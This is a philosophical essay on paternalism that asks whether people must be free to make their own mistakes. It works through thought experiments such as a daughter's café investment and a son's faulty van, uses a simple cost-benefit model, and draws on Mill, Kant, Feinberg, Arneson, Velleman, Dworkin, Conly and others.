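In his essay on enlightenment, Kant says that people need only the freedom to argue in public. An officer must obey his orders and a citizen must pay his taxes, but both may publish their criticisms. Kant evidently believed that people could learn to think for themselves while others still controlled much of what they did. Many of the mistakes he had in mind would be bad arguments, which do far less harm than a failed café. Still, it doesn't follow that he would have let Ana's mother refuse to sign, because the obedience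 he required served public purposes, and he thought that a monarch had no business deciding how his subjects should save their souls.

### A woman who never errs

Suppose Clara makes her own choices all her life, with nobody steering her, and happens never to make a mistake. She picks a trade that suits her, invests in a sound business, marries happily and leaves a declining firm in good time. Each time, she considers her options carefully and takes the one that best serves her aims, given what she could know.

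Clara seems autonomous. She has used every faculty on Mill's list and made her own choices. If she weren't autonomous, a single foolish investment might make her so, which is hard to believe.

A defender of the argument from learning could reply that Clara has never had to recover from a mistake. To run their own lives, people must be able to notice that a plan has failed, admit their part in the failure and change course. But Clara could have practised most of this after ordinary bad luck, such as a flood in her shop. She has only lacked occasions to admit that something was her fault. As a result, she might be smug, impatient with people who make mistakes, or too sure of her next decision. Those are real failings, but plenty of people who run their own lives have them.

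Clara's clean record does not prove that she has good judgment. Her life would look the same from the outside if she had guessed right every time. But if she chose carefully, she would have chosen differently had the facts been different. For example, she would have kept her money if the business had been unsound.

Clara's case shows only that mistakes are not part of what autonomy *is*. She is imaginary, and human beings, who learn by trial and error, may still need to make mistakes to become autonomous. Whether they do is a question for psychology. Everybody who learns to run a life makes mistakes along the way, but that doesn't show that the mistakes are necessary. Everybody also gets tired along the way, and nobody thinks they learn by getting tired. Learners who get something wrong probably do need some sign of it, though the sign may be very mild.

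### An apprentice whose master catches every error

An apprentice joiner sets her saw on the wrong side of the pencil line. Her master stops her hand and asks her to look again. She sees that the board would come out too short by the width of the blade, and moves the saw. She made an error of judgment, but the board is fine. Her master catches all her errors this way for four years.

By the end, she may well be able to cut a joint as accurately as he can. Ruining a board might have taught her faster, since people remember expensive mistakes, but there seems to be nothing she could learn only that way. She is like the child on Kant's rug, who falls but isn't hurt.

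Whether she also learns to work alone depends on how he corrects her. She gets practice at finding faults if he asks her to look for them. If he silently moves the saw, he is doing the checking for her, and she may stop doing it herself, like the man Humboldt describes who stops worrying about his affairs once he sees others taking care of them. She will then have the manual skill but won't notice when she is about to make a mistake.

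If a master catches all his apprentice's errors, neither of them can tell from the furniture how skilled she is. Suppose she sets the saw wrongly once in twenty cuts and he catches it every time. Every table will be perfect, but so would every table if she went wrong once in three cuts. To find out how good she is, he has to stop catching her errors for a while, preferably starting with scrap wood. So even a master who can teach her without letting her make mistakes may need to let her make some to find out whether she has learned.

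As long as he can stop her hand, he has the final say over her work at the bench, so she doesn't govern herself there, however capable she is. She probably doesn't mind, because she agreed to the arrangement and they both want a table that stands level. It would be different if he also corrected her choice of husband or her decision to give up joinery. He might be right even by her own standards, but people choosing a husband or a career are also working out what they want. Mill thought they need practice in this as much as in judging how to get it.

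### Mistakes in a perfect simulation

Noor makes all her mistakes in a perfect simulation. Over ten simulated years she opens a café, trusts the wrong partner, loses her savings, falls into debt and slowly pays it off. When she wakes up, it is the same afternoon she started, her real savings are untouched, and she remembers everything.

Because the simulation is perfect, Noor has learned whatever a real bankruptcy would have taught her, and she may now be an unusually good judge of business partners. So learning doesn't require lasting harm, at least in principle. If she lacks the capacity for autonomy, the reason can't be that her losses weren't real.

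However, if she learned from fear and shame in the simulation, she must have felt them as sharply as a real bankrupt does. A guardian who used such a simulation would have saved her from the debt but not from ten years of worrying about it.

If she knew she was in a simulation, she may have taken risks that she would never take with real money, and she would have learned less about herself. If she didn't know, and someone put her there for her own good without asking, that was an extreme form of paternalism. She could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance to forget, while she was in the simulation, that it wasn't real.

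Once she leaves the simulation, she can use her judgment on her own life, just as a pilot who has crashed only in a simulator can still fly a plane. But suppose her guardian keeps her there permanently because her mistakes there do no harm. She still makes mistakes and learns from them. If she lacks anything, it is the power to make decisions about her real life, so her case supports the claim that autonomy requires choices of one's own. Some people would answer that a simulated life is real enough for the person living it. If so, her mistakes there do harm her, and the guardian has not protected her.

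### Whether adults still need the practice

An opponent of the argument from learning can say that autonomy is a threshold, and that Ana passed it years ago. She is 26, chose her job, rents a flat and pays her bills. On this view, another lesson wouldn't make her more autonomous, just as another driving lesson doesn't make a licensed driver more licensed. So when her mother blocks the investment, Ana loses the chance to learn about cafés but doesn't lose any autonomy.

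Mill and Kant provide some support for this objection. Mill claimed the right to interpret experience in one's own way only for people whose faculties had matured, which excluded children. Kant wrote that nature has long since released adults from other people's direction. Both evidently thought that people reach a point at which they are ready to run their own lives.

One reply is that judgment is specific to a domain. A nurse may make good decisions about patients and still sign a bad lease. In the passage Cohen-Almagor quotes, Mill himself said that people who manage their own affairs become familiar with the subjects they deal with, which suggests that they stay unfamiliar with the rest. Ana has passed the threshold for renting a flat, but perhaps not the one for investing in a business.

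This reply has a drawback. If judgment is specific to a domain, what Ana learns from the café will mostly help her with other investments, and only a little with marriage or illness. The narrower the lesson, the harder it is to show that it's worth her savings. If she never intends to invest again, she may have hardly any use for it.

Another reply is that judgment decays without use. Mill described people who follow custom until their capacities are "withered and starved" and they have no strong wishes of their own. Humboldt's man has initiative at first and gradually loses it. Kant was writing about adults whom nature had released from guardianship, but who had grown fond of it and could no longer manage without it. He thought that if such a man threw off his chains, he would be unsure of himself even when jumping over the narrowest ditch.

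The risk that someone's judgment will decay is a good reason not to take over a whole area of their life. If a husband handles all the money for forty years, his widow may struggle with her first tax return, even if she kept careful accounts before they married. That risk is a much weaker reason not to intervene once. Ana's judgment won't decay just because her mother refused one signature.

The threshold objection also supports paternalism less than it seems to. Many people think that adults have personal sovereignty because they have passed the threshold. If so, an opponent who insists that Ana has passed it has a good answer to the argument from learning, but has also granted that she has a right to decide.

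### Freedom to err

Clara didn't need to make mistakes, the apprentice didn't need to suffer harm, and Noor didn't need to suffer lasting losses. All three needed to make choices, and Noor also needed to be let out. The easiest premise to defend is therefore that people need the freedom to make mistakes, because they develop and keep the capacity for autonomy by making choices that stand even when they are wrong.

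Developing good judgment does not strictly require being able to make mistakes. Suppose that Clara, without knowing it, always had a guardian who would have blocked any mistake, but she never made one, so he never intervened. She deliberated and practiced just as she would have without him, so her judgment must be equally good. But she lacked personal sovereignty, because each of her decisions stood only as long as her guardian agreed with it.

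But people who do make mistakes would soon notice such a guardian, and this would affect how they choose. Suppose Ana makes 300 important decisions in a year and gets 30 wrong, and two of the 30 would ruin her. A guardian who blocks only those two leaves her 298 choices to learn from, including 28 mistakes. But if Ana knows that her guardian always catches the ruinous choices, she also knows that any choice she is allowed to make won't ruin her. She has no reason to look for that kind of danger herself, so she may never learn to see it. If her guardian is her mother, Ana could be ruined by such a choice after her mother dies.

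The revised developmental premise requires only the freedom to make mistakes, so it gives a guardian no reason to want them. If Ana picks a good café, she has still practised choosing, and she keeps her money. Under the original premise, a guardian whose ward always chose well would have some reason to arrange a few failures for her. Teachers sensibly do this with problems on paper, but nobody should do it with someone's savings. The revised premise also lets Ana's mother soften the consequences, as Kant did with his rug, provided she leaves the choice to Ana.

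The revised argument is still much weaker against a single refusal than against a guardian who steps in every time. In some cases it even favours stepping in. Christian Coons and Michael Weber make the general point in their introduction to *Paternalism: Theory and Practice* that if freedom and autonomy are values to promote, limiting them can sometimes produce more of them overall. Their example is Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery. Bankruptcy is much less drastic than slavery, but if it would keep Ana for ten years in a job she couldn't afford to leave, her mother might give her more choices, and more freedom to make mistakes, by refusing to sign.

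Coons and Weber also notice that opponents of paternalism don't generally complain that it fails, and wouldn't welcome a breakthrough that made it succeed. If so, many of them would object to the mother's refusal even if it made Ana a better judge of her own affairs. The argument from learning can't explain that objection, because it is based only on Ana's own good.

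## Whether a mistake has value because it is one's own

One explanation for that objection is that the decision belongs to Ana. Feinberg took this view in *Harm to Self* (1986), his book on paternalism and the criminal law. He wrote that the life a rash person endangers belongs to that person alone, who must therefore decide "for better or worse" what to do with it, as long as other people's interests are not directly involved. Ana may well lose her savings, but they are hers, so her personal sovereignty covers the decision.

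### Sovereignty without lessons

People often confuse this argument with the argument from learning, for instance when they say that everyone has a right to make their own mistakes. Both arguments usually give the guardian a reason to hold back, but in some cases only one of them has much force. Suppose Ana is terminally ill and has two years to live. She will have little use for anything the café teaches her, so the argument from learning gives her mother hardly any reason to sign. But her personal sovereignty is as strong as ever. The reverse is true of a ten-year-old who wants to spend his birthday money on a toy that will break within a day. He will probably learn something, but few people think he has sovereignty over his finances.

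The two arguments also treat Ana's later opinions differently. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, this regret gives nobody the right to stop them, because the present self is in charge. Ana's mother therefore can't defend her refusal by predicting that Ana will be grateful at forty, and Ana doesn't have to predict that she will be glad of the experience then.

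It may seem odd that a mother could violate her daughter's right by withholding her own signature. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, discusses a similar puzzle. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. If her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from a concert, he violates her property rights. Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her if she needs to borrow his car and he hides his own keys instead, because competent adults have a right that nobody else act solely or mainly for their good without their authorisation.

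On this view, Ana's mother wrongs her by refusing purely for Ana's sake. Groll considers the objection that gifts and surprise parties would then be wrong too, and replies that people can normally presume the recipient would welcome them. Ana's mother can't presume that Ana would welcome the refusal, since Ana has asked her to sign.

None of this makes the mistake itself valuable. Someone can defend the right to publish nonsense without thinking the nonsense is worth publishing. Similarly, Feinberg could support Ana's right to invest and still be relieved if she decided not to.

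### Arneson's case against sovereignty

Arneson's main reply is that no right holds regardless of the consequences. Even an important right sometimes protects very little. A person falling from a tall building with two seconds to live still has a right not to be shot, for example, but it protects only those two seconds of life. Interference with people's choices also ranges from slight to severe. A seat belt law is paternalistic, and so is a theocracy that dictates nearly every important decision in its subjects' lives. Arneson thinks it can be right to interfere slightly to save a person from enormous harm, and he calls an absolute ban on doing so fanaticism.

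Arneson's hardest case for Feinberg is Tom, a young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment that may be as small as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom is not mentally ill. He knows he would get over it, but he doesn't care. Feinberg discussed a similar case and accepted that the law should not interfere. Arneson concludes that people are more like trustees of their lives than owners, with a duty to make something worthwhile of them. But one can reject this duty and still think that losing the rest of his life over something so minor is reason enough for somebody to stop Tom.

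Arneson also argues that sovereignty favours people who already choose well. Perfectly prudent people gain almost nothing from paternalism, while poor choosers, who on average have worse lives to begin with, may gain a great deal. Under the argument from learning, but not under sovereignty alone, poor choosers can expect something in return for going without that benefit, because they will become better choosers. Whether they do depends on how well they learn from failure, and the experiments on this are not encouraging.

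These objections count against sovereignty as an absolute right, but much less against a weaker right that only grave harm can outweigh. Even Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, holds that an intervention is justified only if it meets seven conditions. Ana has a job, so losing her savings would make her poorer for some years, a much smaller loss than Tom's would be. The weaker right probably protects her, though it might not if she needed the money for an operation.

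Feinberg might not have applied his argument to Ana's mother. He was writing about criminal law, and Arneson can't find a clear statement of whether Feinberg thought a private person may act paternalistically. Feinberg did allow the state to tax cigarettes partly to discourage people from smoking.

### When a lesson redeems a failure

A second argument is that what people do after a failure can change how bad the failure was for them. The philosopher David Velleman defends a version of this in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He denies that a life's value for the person living it is the sum of their well-being at each moment. If two lives had the same good and bad times in opposite orders, one going from misery to success and the other from success to misery, most people would prefer the life that improves.

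Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He imagines a politician who struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. Even if both would leave him equally well off, the election would reward his struggles, while the lottery would make them superfluous. *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) explains this change of meaning as a change in which evaluations of the earlier event are true and which emotions are appropriate to it. Once the politician has won the election, he can truthfully call his early defeats a preparation, and he has less reason to be bitter about them.

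Velleman's most familiar example is learning from misfortune. He thinks a lesson drawn from the misfortune itself does more than make up for it, because the lesson redeems the misfortune by giving it a place in the person's progress through life. If only the total mattered, an equally good lesson from a book would make up for the loss just as well, and someone invited to learn from a tragedy could fairly reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." Velleman adds that people value learning from their mistakes even when they will never have a chance to repeat them. On this view, Ana would gain something from understanding why her café failed even if she never invested again.

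Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, is stricter about when this happens. Ayumi, a songwriter in one of Liu's examples, leaves her family and friends for Los Angeles, where she never becomes known. While working part-time in a coffee shop, she meets Sergio, who shares her love of the outdoors, and they are happy together for years. Her sacrifice for music led to this relationship, but the relationship doesn't seem to redeem the sacrifice, because music plays no part in their happiness. Ding, by contrast, never compromises when he quarrels with his wife, and they divorce. He realises what he did wrong, becomes more conciliatory, and builds a successful career partly as a result.

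According to Liu, a lesson redeems a mistake if it responds to what went wrong and then contributes something indispensable to a later good. If Ana learns about rents but the knowledge never does her any good, Liu would still count the café as a plain loss, while Velleman apparently would not.

### Why redemption is a poor reason to allow a failure

Liu's way of calculating redemption suggests that it is not a reason for Ana's mother to sign. Liu proposes that a redeemed failure counts for less in the value of the whole life, although it was just as bad at the time. Suppose that losing the café lowers Ana's well-being by 50 units and a later success raises it by 80. If nothing redeems the failure, the total is 30. If a lesson half redeems it, the failure counts for only 25, and the total is 55. If a lesson redeems it completely, the total is 80, which is the value of the success alone.

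But Ana would also reach 80 if she had the later success without losing her savings. If *w* is the weight of the failure, between 0 and 1, the total is 80 − 50*w*, which is never more than 80. So redemption makes a failure less bad for Ana's life without making it better than no failure. Liu avoids giving redemption a separate bonus, because people would then have a reason to create failures to redeem them.

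Velleman would reject this arithmetic, since he thinks no formula connects the value of moments with the value of a life. He also allows that someone might reasonably prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment. If Ana prefers the first, her mother should take that into account. But he allows the opposite preference too, so his view gives guardians no general reason to let people fail.

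The later success might depend on what Ana learned from the café. If so, her mother does have a reason to sign, but that reason is the ordinary argument from learning, and it matters whether Ana could have learned the same thing with a smaller loss.

Ana's mother also has to decide before there is a mistake to redeem. A sailor who loses a leg in a storm may learn patience from it, and may be right that this makes the accident less of a waste. That doesn't excuse a harbourmaster who knew about the storm and didn't warn him.

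People sometimes say that a failure was the best thing that ever happened to them, and some of them may be right. But they can't undo the failure, so they have a strong motive to find something good in it. Liu notes that knowing a bad episode has been redeemed may make it easier to get over. Believing this falsely would probably be just as comforting. Ana could test her opinion by asking whether she would advise a cousin with the same savings to invest in the same café. If she would tell the cousin to keep her money, she probably values what she made of the loss more than the loss itself.

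Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, doubts that redemption is valuable at all. Dunkle thinks lives that improve seem better because they show growth, which is valuable. If that is right, people who grow without failing first have missed nothing.

### Achievement and the possibility of failure

Another argument is that a success is an achievement only if the person could have failed. A runner has little to be proud of if the organisers have fixed the race in her favour. If a guardian prevents all of Ana's failures, her successes may seem hollow in the same way.

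This argument doesn't help much with the café. As von Kriegstein (2024) points out, achievement requires success, and Ana's café will fail. Her mother would not be depriving her of running a successful café, because Ana was never going to run one. But she might deprive Ana of smaller achievements, such as creating a menu that the regulars love.

The argument applies better to a guardian who blocks every venture that would fail. Suppose Ana proposes five cafés, and her guardian rejects the first four. The fifth does well. She can be proud of how she runs it, but hardly of how she picked it. If she instead works out for herself why the first four would fail, and proposes only the fifth, she is like Clara with a guardian who never has to intervene. The choice seems as much her achievement as it would have been without him. So a guardian spoils an achievement by doing the work himself, and he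 can make failure impossible without doing that.

The possibility of failure is also not enough to make a success an achievement. Liu compares two songwriters who made equal sacrifices for their careers. Alexa became famous for her versatility, which she owed to years of unsuccessful experiments. Alexander became famous because he won the lottery and spent the money on publicity. He could easily have failed, since hardly anyone wins the lottery, but his fame is much less of an achievement than hers.

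Even when an achievement requires a real chance of failing, it doesn't require a chance of serious harm. A climber on a rope might not reach the top, and she can be proud if she does, even though a fall would hardly hurt her. So Ana's mother could protect most of Ana's savings and still let the café succeed or fail through Ana's own work.

### Learning the same lesson without the loss

Suppose Ana's mother signs, the café closes, and Ana learns to check the rent. Bea is just like Ana, but her mother refuses to sign and gives her the accounts of a similar café that failed. Bea studies them and learns everything Ana learned. In real life, Bea would probably learn less about herself from the accounts, but suppose she learns just as much. Is anything missing from Bea's life?

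Bea has no failure to redeem, but she doesn't need one. Someone who has already suffered a tragedy has reason to learn from it rather than just read a book, but someone who can still avoid the tragedy can reasonably choose the book. Ana may also be proud of having recovered from her loss. Bea can't have that pride, but she can put the same effort into something that doesn't start with losing her savings.

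But Bea's mother made the decision about the café. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, observes that people looking back on their lives may take satisfaction in having done things their own way, even if they never set out to be autonomous. He thinks this attitude usually reflects a belief that autonomy is good for the person who has it. Bea can't take that satisfaction in a decision she didn't make.

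The case of Dora, who is also just like Ana, shows that the failure isn't part of what Bea is missing. Dora's mother gives her the accounts before the money is due and leaves the choice to her. Dora reads them, does the sums and decides not to invest. Like Bea, she has never lost her savings on a café, but her life doesn't seem to lack anything that Ana's has. If failing were valuable in itself, Dora's life would lack that value.

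Dora's mother was lucky that Dora found the accounts convincing. Ana has already heard her mother out and still wants to invest, so her mother can't leave her the decision without also letting her fail. Her mother has to ask how much making the decision herself matters to Ana. Arneson agrees that autonomy is a key part of a good life and that a life of following orders would be a bad one, but he thinks forcing someone away from disaster can still make their life better. Blocking the investment would take away one decision among thousands, and for most people that would matter less than their savings. But Ana might prefer losing the money to having her mother decide for her. If so, blocking the investment would leave her worse off by her own standard, even though her mother is right about the café.

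## When the lesson is worth the harm

Even if Ana would rather keep her savings than have the final say, she might still gain more from the lesson than she loses on the café. The weighing premise is that she would. The premise is plausible when the harm is a few scratches from a cat and very implausible when it is a coma, but most mistakes lie in between. A rough calculation can show what matters in those cases.

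### Putting a price on a lesson

Leo, who is 22 and delivers furniture, is about to buy a secondhand van without having it inspected. His father, a mechanic, can hear that the gearbox is failing and has told him so, but Leo thinks he worries too much. The seller is an old friend of the father's and would call off the sale if the father asked. Should he?

A simple model of what Leo gains by making the mistake is

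net gain = *n* × *r* × *q* × *d* × *L* − *C*

where

- *n* is the number of similar choices he will face later (say 40, counting vans, trailers and tools),
- *r* is the share of those choices that he will face without a guardian (0.5),
- *q* is the chance that he learns from the mistake (0.5),
- *d* is how much the lesson lowers his chance of a mistake each time (0.2, for example from 30 to 10 percent),
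- *L* is the loss from each later mistake ($1,000), and
- *C* is the harm now ($1,500 for a new gearbox).

These numbers are made up for illustration. Leo will make 20 purchases without his father. If the breakdown teaches him to have machines inspected, he will make four fewer bad purchases. He has an even chance of learning this, so on average he makes two fewer and saves $2,000, which leaves him $500 better off after paying for the gearbox.

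The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| | Value of the lesson | Harm now | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo buys the van | $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| He buys it, but will make only 5 percent of later purchases alone | $200 | $1,500 | −$1,300 |
| He buys it, and the breakdown also loses him his main customer | $2,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
| His father stops the sale and explains why | $800 | $0 | $800 |

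In the last row, Leo has only a 0.2 chance of learning, because he never sees the van break down and may go on thinking that his father fusses. But he loses nothing by hearing the explanation, so he still does better than if he had bought the van. A defender of the argument from learning therefore has to show that failure leaves people better off than the best other way of teaching them, not just that they learn from it.

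With these numbers, the lesson is not quite worth the harm. The lesson from the breakdown is worth $1,200 more to Leo than the explanation, but the breakdown costs him $1,500. Letting the breakdown happen would be better only if the repair cost less than $1,200 or Leo's chance of learning from the breakdown were above 57.5 percent.

If the present mistake does as much harm as each later one, the breakdown is better for Leo than the explanation only if he will face at least 17 similar purchases alone. People cook 17 dinners in less than a month, but hardly anyone buys 17 houses, so the argument from learning works much better for small, frequent choices than for the large decisions its defenders often have in mind.

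In the café case, the harm outweighs the lesson. Suppose Ana's savings are $40,000, and she will consider five more investments of this kind, four of them without her mother. Suppose also that a later mistake would cost her $20,000, and that *q* and *d* are the same as Leo's. The lesson is then worth $8,000, so losing her savings would leave her $32,000 worse off overall. Even if she were certain to learn, and the lesson cut her chance of a mistake by 50 percentage points, she would only break even. If she wanted to invest only $4,000, and losing it would teach her as much, her mother should sign.

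But "similar" is vague. If Ana learned from the café to get independent advice before any large commitment, *n* would also include mortgages and job offers, and the lesson would be worth more.

### What the model leaves out

Like Ana, Leo could learn the wrong thing. If there is a 0.2 chance that the breakdown makes him worse at buying machines by as much as the right lesson would make him better, the net gain falls from $500 to −$300.

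The model also assumes that if Leo doesn't learn now, he never will. But he might learn the same thing next year from a $200 trailer with a bent axle. His father can reasonably stop the sale of the van and let him buy the trailer.

Leo's father also partly determines *r*. If he plans to stop every bad purchase, Leo will face few of them alone, so each lesson will seem worthless and each refusal justified. To avoid this circular reasoning, he should compare different ways of treating Leo over the years rather than take his own future refusals for granted.

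The model also leaves out resentment. If Leo's father blocks the sale, Leo may stop telling him about his plans, and then his father can't warn him about the next van.

The value of choosing is missing too, and it varies by activity. Dworkin's 1972 paper contrasts seat belts, which hardly affect what people can do in a car, with a ban on mountain climbing, which could take away something central to a climber's identity. Leo's van is probably closer to the seat belt case, while the café could be closer to the climbing case if Ana has wanted one since she was twelve.

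One could put a rough value on the resentment and the lost choice, and count both in favour of letting Leo buy the van. Rights are harder to include in the calculation. Someone who thinks Leo has an absolute right to buy a bad van will ignore the calculation, while someone who believes in a weaker right might accept it but insist that blocking the purchase be much better than allowing it.

### Irreversible harm

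Some mistakes do so much damage that the person can't use the lesson. Dworkin singles out decisions that leave people unable to make reasoned choices, such as taking addictive drugs or anything else that destroys their mental or physical capacities. In the model, such a decision makes *C* very large and brings *n* close to zero. If *n* is zero, the lesson is worth nothing, however well the person has learned it.

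Dworkin thinks rational people know how irrational they can be, so they would agree in advance to let others keep them from decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, much as they might take out insurance. He considers each feature important. Someone who takes up chess will lose some free time and may find the game hard to give up, but it won't wreck her life. Dworkin allows that one might argue the same about heroin if addicts had a cheap and adequate supply.

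Ana could probably save another $40,000 in about ten years. She wouldn't get those years back, but every choice uses up time, so lost time alone can't make a mistake irreversible. A mistake is reversible if the person can still choose differently afterward, and Ana could, with a job and decades ahead of her. So her mother can't appeal to the insurance argument, even though the café is a bad investment and a poor way to learn.

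Dworkin would also require the authorities to prove how serious and how likely the harm is, and he would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. If the authorities could achieve the same end without restricting anyone's liberty, they would have to do so, even at great expense. For people who want to end their lives, he suggests a waiting period and perhaps a board that must talk with them but can't forbid suicide.

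*Why Not Nudge?*, a review of Cass Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* in Behavioral Scientist, suggests a simpler rule, that people should make mistakes but others should try to prevent the catastrophic ones, or even just the big ones. This is sensible advice for a parent who has to decide quickly, but the size of a mistake is only one consideration. A small mistake isn't worth allowing if it teaches nothing, and a fairly big one may be worth allowing early in a career, when the person has many similar decisions ahead.

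### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Conly (2013) doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices, because people often only "sort of know" the risks they run. She would instead judge every paternalistic intervention by whether it does more good than harm, including the distress it causes. By this test, she would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory savings and limit how much people can borrow.

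Conly claims that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, and that pointing this out to them isn't enough. She doesn't want to tell them what to value. Most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, yet after years of public education and higher prices, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she was writing. She compares such people to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and says she would grab his arm if he didn't believe a warning.

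Leo doesn't believe his father's warning either, but the man with the antifreeze would probably die, and Leo will only have to pay for a gearbox. By Conly's own test, the two cases could come out differently.

She has two answers to people who say that we learn from our mistakes. Often we don't, because the biases that led us to make a bad choice also keep us from seeing that it turned out badly. Sometimes we learn too late, like a smoker who understands the danger only once he has cancer. In the model, *q* is low in the first case and *n* is low in the second.

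In *Expert Paternalism*, the legal scholar Blumenthal agrees that people often fail to learn, most obviously from dangerous or one-off choices but also from ordinary ones. Businesses can make learning harder. Glaeser's *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) refers to substantial evidence that suppliers can manipulate what their customers believe. For example, a lender who profits from a bad loan has an incentive to let the borrower blame bad luck.

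Conly concedes that people get better at making decisions by making them. They learn to predict what will happen and get used to committing themselves, which can be frightening at first. If others always save them from the results, they will be like poker players who have only played for plastic chips and suddenly find themselves at a high-stakes table in Las Vegas.

Her reply draws on Aristotle, who thought people learn to act well by acting well under the guidance of teachers and laws. She says that when littering became illegal in the United States, people stopped doing it and eventually came to look down on it. So good paternalistic laws might improve even the choices they don't cover.

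This works for littering because the right action is nearly always the same. Good leases vary, so nobody can learn to choose one by habit alone. Aristotle's learners also practice the right action, and Ana gets no such practice if her mother merely blocks a bad lease by refusing to sign. Her mother would follow Aristotle more closely by insisting that Ana have every lease checked before she asks for a signature.

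Conly also thinks that dependence can be harmless. If public schools closed, most parents would not know how to educate their children, but people generally take this as a reason to keep the schools open rather than as an argument against them. In the model, reliable help of this kind makes *r* small, so people lose little by not learning to do without it. A school system is more durable than a mother, and a guardian who never left would be more durable still.

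Conly's argument doesn't settle what Ana's mother should do, because Conly exempts careers and marriages. She thinks nobody knows enough to predict who will succeed at what. Twelve publishers rejected J. K. Rowling, and a studio judged that Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act. Ana's mother does know that the café will fail. But Conly adds that holding people back from a dream job harms them greatly, and if the café is Ana's dream, this applies however much her mother knows.

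### How protection can make people careless

Conly and Blumenthal are mainly concerned with how little people learn when left unprotected, while Klick and Mitchell (2006), in *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, ask how protection affects people's judgement. They complain that legal scholars who propose paternalistic policies usually treat decision-making as static, when a policy can change how well people decide. Economists already recognise moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Klick and Mitchell want to add "cognitive hazard", the possibility that a bias becomes more harmful because a policy shields people from its effects.

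This doesn't require people to learn much from any particular failure. A driver who has never had an accident may still drive carefully because she could have one. So even if Conly is right that people are bad at learning from their mistakes, protecting them could still make them worse at choosing, as Klick and Mitchell argue.

Even a small effect would matter to Leo. Suppose his father's refusal makes him slightly less careful, raising his chance of a mistake by two percentage points in each of the 20 purchases he will make alone. The extra mistakes would cost him $400 on average, so stopping the sale and explaining why would be worth $400 rather than $800, less than the $500 he gains from the breakdown. One refusal probably wouldn't make him less careful, since he can't count on his father knowing the next seller, but a long series of refusals might.

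Klick and Mitchell do not reject all paternalism. They want policymakers to consider how much harm a bias does, whether accommodating it makes it worse, and whether education or something else could reduce it. They think education is the better option for some biases, and that for others it may be best to do nothing, because people differ so much in how irrational they are.

Laws can't account for all these differences. Conly admits that a ban on jumping over canyons, which would protect most teenagers, would have been bad for the stuntman Evel Knievel. She accepts such losses because all laws occasionally do harm. But Leo's father is deciding only for Leo, so he can't excuse a decision that is bad for Leo by pointing out that it would have been good for most sons.

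Knowing someone well may still not be enough. Blumenthal lists the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman among the critics who raise the "knowledge problem", a version of Mill's point about self-knowledge that draws on Friedrich Hayek's attack on central planning. Rizzo and Whitman also discuss how people correct their own biases. For example, someone who knows he overspends may leave his credit card at home. If a guardian also limits his spending, he could end up spending less than he really wants to.

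Blumenthal replies that experts have biases too, but usually make better decisions than laypeople. That is a good reason to trust Leo's father about gearboxes, but a much weaker reason to trust his estimate of *q*, which depends on how Leo will interpret a breakdown that hasn't happened yet. If his father is sure about the van but unsure whether Leo would learn the lesson, he can still use the model to find out which guess matters most. In this case it is whether Leo is much more likely to learn from a broken gearbox than from an explanation.

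Bill Glod, who wrote *Why It's OK to Make Bad Choices*, is more hostile to paternalism. In *Why Opposition to State Paternalism Matters*, he uses the argument from learning against the state. In another essay, he presents the objection that misjudgements are as much a part of a person's development as happy results, along with the reply of a paternalist who asks why anyone would want the freedom to do what she herself agrees would harm her.

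He also points out that other people can learn from a failure. Earlier generations learned from their mistakes which mushrooms are poisonous and which flood plains to avoid. Similarly, he thinks a gambler who goes bankrupt in public may discourage others from gambling, whereas one who loses his money in an illegal game is unlikely to talk about it. The model includes only the learner's own future choices, so it leaves out this benefit.

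Counting what other people learn from a mistake would strengthen the case for some experiments more than others. The first person to try mercury as a medicine taught the world something, but many cafés have already closed because the rent was too high, so Ana's neighbours would learn very little if hers did too. Letting her fail as a warning to them also wouldn't be for her own good, so it isn't part of the argument from learning.

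Glod ultimately opposes paternalism because he thinks people deserve respect as sources of their own judgements, whether or not they learn or otherwise benefit from their freedom. He is happy to use a financial adviser, but only because he chose the adviser and can dismiss him. He is also writing mostly about the state, and thinks paternalism between private individuals is better judged case by case. So one could agree with nearly everything he says about the government and still think Leo's father should call the seller.

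Sunstein also takes the objection from learning seriously, although he defends nudges. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, he says that people can learn valuable lessons from mistakes about diets, drinks, love or investments. If the government enrols them in a savings plan by default, they are less likely to learn how to choose one. For anyone who cares about this learning, he suggests active choosing. People must then choose without a default, so they get practice and nobody steers them towards a particular option.

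Pension choices give people practice but very little feedback. In The New York Review of Books, Sunstein notes that many American employees had not joined retirement plans even when joining was clearly in their interest, and that enrolling them by default raised participation. Those enrolled by default probably lost little opportunity to learn. Active choosing makes more sense for something like a phone contract, where a bad choice shows up on the next bill.

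Oliver (2023), in *The authors of our own lives*, prefers education to both defaults and bans. He worries that if the state steers someone into a pension plan, she will stop looking for one that suits her better. That is a loss for someone who would have looked, but the employees in Sunstein's example hadn't joined any plan.

### Who pays for the lesson

The same mistake can cost two people very different amounts. If Leo can't pay for the gearbox, he can borrow his father's van for a month. Mina, who also delivers furniture, has no savings and no family nearby. She has to borrow money at a high interest rate, and the same breakdown costs her $3,000.

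Being poor doesn't by itself make the lesson less worthwhile. If later mistakes would also cost Mina twice as much as they cost Leo, the lesson is worth $4,000 to her, and her net gain is $1,000, twice his. She may also have nobody to check her later purchases, which would make the lesson even more valuable.

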